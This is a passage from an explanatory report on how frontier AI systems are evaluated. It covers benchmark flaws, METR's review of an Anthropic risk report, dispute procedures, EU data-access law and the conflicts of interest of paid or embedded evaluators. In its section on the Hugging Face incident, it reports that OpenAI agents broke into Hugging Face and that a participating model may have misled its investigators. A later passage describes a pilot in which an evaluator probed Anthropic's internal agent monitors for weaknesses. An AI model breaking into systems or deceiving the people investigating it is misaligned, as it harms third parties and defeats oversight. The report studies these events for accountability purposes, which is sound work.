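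The audit was less informative about the benchmark as a whole because the staff selected problems that a model often failed, which are the most likely to have tests that reject good answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the whole set was faulty, while OpenAI's audit alone implied 16 percent. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review using AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others were so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a model's score, and removing them may raise some models' scores and lower others'.

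Developers and evaluators have also disagreed about which of the 500 Verified problems to count. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI left out 23 when it tested GPT-5. A model that solves 360 of the remaining 477 problems scores 75.5 percent, but it would score 72 percent if the 23 omitted problems counted as failures. Epoch expects its omissions to have very little effect, because models had solved most of the 16 in tests run elsewhere. Still, a 3-point difference could reverse the order of two leading models, and each developer decides for itself how to count.

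### METR disputes Anthropic's reasoning

The most detailed public dispute about what results mean concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

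The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 45 percent, so 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low.

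Five respondents had at first given a higher answer. After Anthropic's staff contacted them, the Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

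METR knew these details because Anthropic had shared non-public documents, including the survey questions, notes on the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of AI research inside the company. METR also drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

METR graded each disagreement by severity. It found no "critical" issues, which would have made it reject the main conclusion, but it found several "significant" ones, which leave real uncertainty about part of the argument. One was that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Another was that Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences.

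METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. The months of public use are good evidence about the model, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. METR's agreement therefore does little to show that what Anthropic knew at the time justified the release.

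The review began officially on March 6. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On April 27 it delivered two versions. The original judged the Risk Report as it stood, and the updated version took account of two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR expected Anthropic to state that one respondent had never directly answered the question, and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. METR recommended that readers use the original and said it would publish another update if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion.

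The two corrections addressed two of the nine issues in METR's original review, and both concerned only the description of the survey. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1 percent, but only for future surveys.

METR had no power to compel any of this. Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto publication of the whole review, but it used neither. It let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This gave METR some protection, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said that in future it wanted companies to have only the right to redact, and in October Anthropic accepted roughly that arrangement for embedded evaluators.

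METR, a reviewer with access but no authority, obtained unpublished evidence, found a misreported survey answer and published its objections. That is much more than outsiders got in the FrontierMath dispute. The arrangement would have faced a harder test if METR had found a critical issue before release, when publishing it might have cost Anthropic sales.

### Arbitrators, panels and "insufficient evidence"

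Kalkar and colleagues propose a formal system for settling disputes over results as part of their design for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority would approve. The system separates disputes about access from disputes about findings and sends each to people who took no part in the original evaluation.

Before testing, the evaluator would write a plan that sets out the question, the exact version of the system, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. An oversight body would check that the requests for information were proportionate. The evaluator could change the plan later but would have to document and justify each change. Its report would distinguish the planned tests from any later exploration.

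In the virus example, the plan could require the evaluator to remove any question with a faulty answer, for every model. The company would have to accept 51 percent, because it could no longer choose the rule after seeing which one helped. A plan that named the exact version of a model would also have exposed the difference between Meta's two versions of Maverick. A plan would have helped METR less, because METR's main complaint was that the chosen method, a survey with a coarse scale, could not support the conclusion. The oversight body would need enough expertise to notice that kind of weakness in advance.

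If a company objected to a request for information, it would have to suggest an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitration authority would decide whether the company must comply or whether its alternative was good enough. The decision would be final and legally binding.

If an evaluator found a problem, the company could fix it and have the evaluator retest the system, or it could explain why it disagreed. In that case, a *skilled IVO panel* of one or more other approved evaluators, paid from a common fund, would give a second opinion. Kalkar and colleagues adapted this idea from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an independent expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record.

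It is sensible that the arbitrator would give orders and the panel only opinions. An evaluator can't test a model that a company won't hand over, so somebody has to settle disputes over access before work can continue. But two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a survey of 16 people shows anything, and an order would not make either of them right. Kalkar and colleagues describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts", which regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would use to make their own decisions.

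The proposal also allows an evaluator to conclude that there is *insufficient evidence*. Suppose the company in the virus example won't provide a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests. An evaluator that can only report a pass or a fail may pass the model because it found nothing wrong in the version it saw. With a third option, it can report that it could not tell and explain why.

Kalkar and colleagues give an example from Michigan, where state auditors asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to supply it in a complete, credible and timely form, which hampered later audits. Failing to hand over information may also be innocent, because sometimes the information doesn't exist.

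The third option, "insufficient evidence", discourages secrecy only if a company loses something by not passing. A developer that can release its model without anyone's approval may be content with that verdict, which sounds better than "dangerous". If a law, an insurer or a large customer required a positive finding, the same verdict would hurt the developer. An evaluator afraid of being wrong might then overuse it, which is presumably why the proposal requires the conclusion to be well supported.

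### Europe's procedure for reluctant platforms

The EU already has a legal procedure for overcoming a technology company's objections to outside research. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines so they can study risks to society. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. Article 40 shows how an access dispute can work when a company can't simply refuse, though it doesn't give researchers a right to run safety tests on unreleased models.

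A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision, and for many companies that country is Ireland. The coordinator checks, among other things, that the researcher is independent of commercial interests and needs the data for the research. If satisfied, it sends the platform a formal request.

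The platform has 15 days to object, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. It can object only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that handing the data over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.

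The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. A platform that dislikes the coordinator's decision has five working days to ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator may decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation may last at most 40 more. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, although they may justify stricter security.

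Kalkar and colleagues cite Article 40 as a precedent, and their rule about proposing alternatives closely resembles it. Their arbitrator would be more independent, because under Article 40 the coordinator that made the request also rules on the objection. Article 40 is stronger in that it allows objections only on narrow grounds and sets a deadline for almost every step, while their description of the arbitration authority and the panel includes no deadlines. Article 40 has nothing like the panel because it covers only access and leaves disputes about findings to ordinary academic debate.

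Researchers have little experience yet with the stages where platforms can object. One team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days, roughly the legal limit for a decision. The application failed on five of seven points, including proof of independence from commercial interests, so TikTok did not have to object (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). In May the Commission was still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

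### Appeals and delay

A serious objection to the proposed system is that a company with a large legal budget could use appeals to delay a finding until it no longer mattered, since frontier models become outdated so quickly. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure of about two months between new models at the leading companies. If a platform used every stage of Article 40 after receiving a request, including mediation, its objections could take about four months. Adding the 80 working days for the original application brings the total to nearly eight months. An AI developer could release three or four models in that time, and the evaluator might win access to one that hardly anyone still used.

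A company can stall even when the law gives researchers a right to data, as the social network X did. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public and lets the platforms decide on applications themselves. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) reported in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data Under the DSA* that X accepted only 4.7 percent of applications. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last*, described applicants who faced repeated rounds of questions. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It treated a processing time of more than two months as undue delay, according to the German article *Digital Services Act*.

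Researchers can also run out of time. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues noted that the group had lost an earlier case about the German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue.

X's conduct is weaker evidence against formal appeals than it may seem. X could stall because it decided on the applications itself, and an outside decision-maker with a 15-day limit would have removed much of that power. Companies can also cause delays when there is no appeals process. Epoch had to wait for permission to name its sponsor. METR's review took more than seven weeks from its official start to the final drafts, and Anthropic could then have blocked it.

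How much a developer gains from delaying an appeal depends mainly on which requirements apply in the meantime. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model needs stronger safeguards, and the appeal takes four months. If the company can keep selling the model unchanged, it gains four months of sales even if it loses the appeal. Requiring the safeguards from the start would make the company want a quick decision, but it would also burden a safe model for four months whenever the evaluator had made a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the finding and the company's objection together immediately, and to require safeguards during the appeal only where the alleged harm is severe.

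Disputes over access need a different remedy, because the evaluator has no results to publish until it has run the test. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra. Even a two-week arbitration would have outlasted that evaluation. The testing period would have to restart when the evaluator received what it needed, and the company would have to delay the release. Otherwise, a company could win by arguing until the deadline passed.

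Deadlines for arbitrators and panels do not bind the courts. Under the European rules, a platform can sue before, during or after mediation. The law firm Matheson notes that companies may also be able to challenge a coordinator's request through appeals under Irish broadcasting law, which have tight time limits. X is contesting its fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced it will support the challenge. A nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen staff could hardly afford a court case like this over every disputed finding, so a public authority would need to defend the findings instead.

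## What makes an evaluator independent

Suppose a foundation pays a university team to rerun the 200 questions in the virus example. The company lends the team a version of its model that refuses most questions about viruses, and the contract lets the company approve the team's report before publication. The team's leader used to run research at the company. The team is financially independent of the company, but it still depends on the company for access to the model and permission to publish, and its leader may be judging the work of old friends.

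*Independence* is an evaluator's freedom to choose its methods, reach its conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the company it tests. A company can gain such influence through money, access, control over publication, or personal ties and a shared outlook. An evaluator can be free of one of these influences and still be subject to another. For example, a consulting firm might have unrestricted access to the company's offices and no personal ties there, but still have a large fee at stake.

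### Why a paid evaluator might be lenient

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can drop one that brings bad news. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a company and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an unfavourable report raises its chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, honesty costs it $3 million on average. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of exposing a falsely favourable report, and exposure would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost business, leniency costs it only $1 million on average. Honesty would cost less than leniency if the chance of exposure rose above 15 percent, or if the company could not decide who got the contract.

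An evaluator can be lenient without lying. It can resolve problems with faulty test questions in its client's favour, skip a last round of elicitation or call a worrying result "preliminary". Each choice might be defensible, and the evaluator may not notice that they all favour the client.

An evaluator that takes no fee faces similar pressure if it needs access to the company's models. After an unfavourable report, the company can choose not to invite it back. The evaluator's staff would then have less to study, and its donors would have less reason to give.

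### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency, such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P), gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The top grade is triple-A. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds.

Credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times, so Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, could compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where it had the most to gain from leniency.

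The agencies later applied the same business model to securities built from home loans. According to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), Moody's gave a triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and 83 percent of those it rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used, a practice known as ratings shopping.

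*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) looked for leniency in the ratings of 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that repackage other debts. A leading agency often overrode its own model and made the triple-A portion larger than the model implied. The securities that gained most from these adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

Leniency does not explain the whole collapse. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. The bond study is better evidence about the effect of payment because it compares two agencies rating the same bonds. But AI evaluators are more like the agencies that rated mortgage securities, because a few large banks brought those agencies much of that business. The United States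 has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so an evaluator that lost one as a client would struggle to replace it.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that began with a court order in 1996, the most polluting plants had to have their emissions audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

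Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate.
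- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. At least 52 percent of plants were therefore breaking the limit while auditors reported that they met it.

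Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

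The experiment changed four things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements, or how much the central pool would have achieved without either. In the earlier calculation's terms, random assignment removed the plant's power to punish an honest auditor, and the repeat measurements raised the chance of catching a dishonest one. A reform that only paid evaluators from a central pool would leave out much of what the experiment tested.

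Several features of the Gujarat scheme have no close match in AI. The engineers could repeat a measurement and compare it with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator could rerun a sample of coding tasks, but it could not check whether a company's case for releasing a model was sound by repeating a test. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. Few organisations can test a model for biology risks, so random assignment might always select from the same three.

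The audits also depended on the regulator's power. The plants could not opt out, and they cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. A developer that invites evaluators can withdraw the invitation if a lottery assigns it a strict one. The most applicable finding is that the same auditors reported differently when someone else chose, paid and checked them. A developer's assurance that its evaluators are honest is therefore not enough to answer concerns about leniency.

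### Three recent cases

Three arrangements from the summer and autumn of 2026 combine the four parts of independence in different ways. The third involves a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026.

| | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | AVERI at Google DeepMind |
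|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Anthropic pays | No fee, but AVERI accepts free use of models from AI companies |
| Access | Six days on site; no use of the main model involved | More limited than METR's access at Anthropic | One small model, which AVERI could test but not inspect |
| Publication | Detailed public report; OpenAI could redact | More limited rights than METR's at Anthropic | Method public, results confidential |
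| Ties | An investigator's spouse joined the board of OpenAI's foundation | The two companies sell services together | AVERI's head once worked for a competitor of Google |

#### METR and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI invited METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its team took no fee but accepted an estimated $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. The team needed the models because the records were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis, and METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled the team.

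OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The agreement excluded questions about how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company handled the incident. These may be the questions where an independent answer would have been most useful.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, partly to fill gaps METR had pointed out in the data. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts, and the team spoke with nine researchers. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself says that a thorough investigation would include running every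 model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, although METR could describe the terms of the work. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases METR marked in the text. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

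In a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR was unpaid, yet it acknowledged the kind of pressure that critics usually attribute to fees. The disclosure helps readers allow for that pressure, but they can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

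A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended, but that doesn't settle whether talks about the board seat began before then. A disclosure rule could cover such talks.

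#### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture's first tie to Anthropic was commercial. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on Claude for about 30,000 of the consulting firm's staff, and a joint product to help companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it would also pay the firm to evaluate Claude. A damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture helps sell.

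On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators need in order to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, their minimum conditions were that an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, that the two should have no other significant business with each other, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture fails the second condition. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic's own criteria also require evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

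Accenture's size is the best point in its favour, because it could survive losing Anthropic much more easily than a small firm could. Even if Accenture received the whole $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people working on an account can depend on the client even when their firm does not. Enron's fees were also less than 1 percent of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

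Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It said Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

#### AVERI and Google DeepMind

AVERI worked without pay and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes AVERI's project with Google, a pilot test of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that was much narrower than a full audit of a company.

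An evaluator that tests a private model over the internet normally has to send its questions to the company, which could then train on them. If the company handed over the model instead, it would risk losing its most valuable secret. AVERI and Google used a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides first approved the software that would run inside. The questions and the model then entered in encrypted form, and the hardware produced proof that it was running the approved software. Only AVERI could decrypt and mark the answers.

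The method protects the evaluator's choice of questions very well but gives less protection elsewhere. Some of Google's code was too complicated to check in this way, and AVERI accepted that. The computer was in Google's cloud, and Google's own services verified the hardware's proof. AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report. The public learned that an unpaid outsider had tested the model, but no safety score was published to show whether it had done well.

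### Who controls the report

In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Yet as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

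A trade secret can also be evidence about safety. Suppose Anthropic trained a model in a new way that made it better at hiding its intentions. A competitor would like to know the method, and so would anyone judging the risk. If an evaluator had to leave the method out of its report, it might still state its conclusion, but readers could not check the reasoning.

By mid-October, Anthropic had settled on three tiers of evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. The third tier, so far only METR, adds access much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can publicly object to them without revealing what was cut. SecureBio is in the first tier and might move up after its current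 review.

METR's embedded team therefore has better terms than METR had at OpenAI in the summer, but customer data, legally protected documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Clubic reported that METR must also keep the team's work secret from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

The tiers give new evaluators, who might mishandle confidential information, time to earn the company's trust. But the tiers also let the company decide who moves up. A first-tier evaluator that hopes for better access has a reason to be agreeable, and the company can veto its early reports if it is not.

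Reuters reported two other ideas under discussion to prevent leaks. Company staff might watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time. The second restriction would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one company and prevent it from comparing practices across the industry.

### The OpenAI dismissals

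Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to employees. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and a dispute followed over whether it had fired them for such conversations.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quoted the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

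Korbak and Balesni instead believed that OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to third parties.

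Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a real confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information the evaluator needed. The public evidence doesn't show what the three shared or exactly which rule they broke, so it isn't enough to determine who was right.

The dismissals could affect future evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than they are allowed to, and an evaluator working inside the company would then hear only what management was willing to share. In the same month, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would also help, by protecting honest employees and making a real breach easier to prove.

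### A small circle

Critics of METR and similar groups often care less about money than about the evaluators themselves, many of whom used to work for the companies they now test. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and Curi noted that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

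The critics also point to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and donors linked to the movement funded much of the early research on AI safety. Some of these donors and researchers have links to both the evaluators and the companies.

This criticism combines two accusations, that evaluators will go easy on their friends at AI companies and that they will exaggerate dangers they already believe in. METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report fits neither accusation very well, since METR embarrassed Anthropic over a survey answer but agreed that the risk was very low. A single review can't rule out either bias.

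A shared outlook probably affects which tests evaluators choose more than how they score them. People who see loss of control over AI as the greatest danger will write tests for that. Others might have started with fraud, or with bad medical advice in languages other than English. An evaluator could measure honestly and still overlook a harm because nobody it knows worries about it. Disclosing shareholdings and former employers would not reveal this influence.

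Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to testing its models. Much of this is true. An investigator who had never seen how a company trains its agents might not know which records to ask for. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

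The proposed alternatives also have problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but then the evaluators would be the companies' rivals instead of their friends. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients, but a contractor may also want to sell AI services to the AI companies' customers.

Evaluators have ties to AI developers because expertise is scarce, but those ties may still be harmful. An organisation can keep the expertise and limit the developer's influence by choosing someone without such ties to lead the work, or by adding people from other fields. For instance, a former OpenAI researcher could help plan a test of OpenAI's model while a hospital pharmacologist and a fraud investigator help decide which harms to look for.

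### What the standards require

Besides disclosure, the AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to what the evaluator is examining. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard does not describe concretely which kinds of access are needed in which circumstances.

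One proposal sets out three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, the evaluator puts questions to the model, sees its answers and gets very little background information. At the middle level, it also sees some of the model's internal calculations and learns a good deal about how the model works. At the highest, it has full access to the model's internals and can train the model further, which may bring out abilities that questions alone would miss. An evaluator with the lowest level of access can fail to find a dangerous ability even if it receives no money from the company.

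*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with money and personal ties. It proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait through a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

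One proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. It recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet, so even a good audit today requires some trust in the company.

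Proposals for embedded evaluation go further on access and publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see, and that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if other mechanisms failed, to a government body.

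They base their case partly on a METR pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The pilot is good evidence that an insider's view can reveal things outside tests would miss. It is weaker evidence about independence, because finding weaknesses that a company wants to fix doesn't put the evaluator at odds with the company.

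These documents specify what an independent evaluator should be able to do much more precisely than what happens when a company refuses. A company could call an embarrassing detail a trade secret, and readers would have to trust the evaluator to object, which it might hesitate to do for the reason METR gave in its footnote. Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. The public learned that SecureBio had only four days with Astra, but nothing in a voluntary standard obliged OpenAI to wait longer.

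The people who write these proposals also belong to the small circle that critics describe. The paper on embedded assessments has eight authors, and four of them also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Evaluators would gain work and influence if governments adopted the recommendations. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and several of them would restrict evaluators.

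From January 2028, Illinois's law SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "retain a third party" each year to audit whether they comply with the law, and to publish a summary. The developers will still hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

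## To whom evaluators answer

The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that Illinois's law creates no system for licensing or overseeing the auditors that developers must hire. An auditor that carelessly missed a serious danger might lose a client, but no licensing body could require it to explain.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined *accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister, or an institution, such as a court.

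In the virus example, a licensing agency might ask the outside evaluator why it counted the 12 faulty questions in the company's favour. If the answer was poor, the agency could withdraw the evaluator's licence. Bovens requires only that such consequences be possible, and allows someone other than the forum to impose them. An ombudsman usually can't punish a government agency, but can report it to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister.

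### Two imaginary testers

Imagine a rich retired engineer who tests every frontier model at home. She has no ties to any company and her results are always right, but she is accountable to nobody. She publishes one number per model and answers no letters, so other people cannot tell whether she is right. If she has decided that helping a hacker is worse than helping a swindler, nobody can make her defend that choice. Publishing all her questions and code would make her work transparent and let readers find mistakes, but she could still ignore them.

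Suppose a testing firm answers fully to the five developers that hire it. They read its working papers, question its staff and can end its contract over poor work, so the firm meets every part of Bovens' definition of accountability. But developers will mostly ask whether it finished on time, kept their secrets and treated them as fairly as their rivals. They have less reason to ask whether it overlooked a danger to hospital patients, who have no way to question the firm themselves.

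The second tester is closer to current practice. The Frontier Model Forum says developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a system built around developers' questions can look independent even when evaluators work largely on the developers' terms.

Evaluators can answer to someone without giving up their independence. A judge must give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling, but no minister may tell the judge beforehand what to decide. Bovens separates accountability, which looks back at what someone did, from control, which also includes giving orders in advance.

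### Four evaluators and their forums

| Evaluator | Main forum | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit, such as METR | Its board, and the officials who oversee charities | The board dismisses its leaders, or a court closes it for misusing its funds |
| A commercial index, such as Artificial Analysis | Its owners | They dismiss its managers or close the business |
| A state institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | The minister responsible, who answers to Parliament | The government closes it |
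| A developer's own testing team | The company's management and board | Dismissal |

Charity regulators check whether a nonprofit has spent its money on its stated purpose, so they are unlikely to examine its marking guide for a biology test. Donors may look more closely, but they are self-selected and can stop giving for any reason. Nonprofits also differ in how much they depend on AI companies for access. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a commenter from the safety group Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing for Redwood but "by no means an existential threat".

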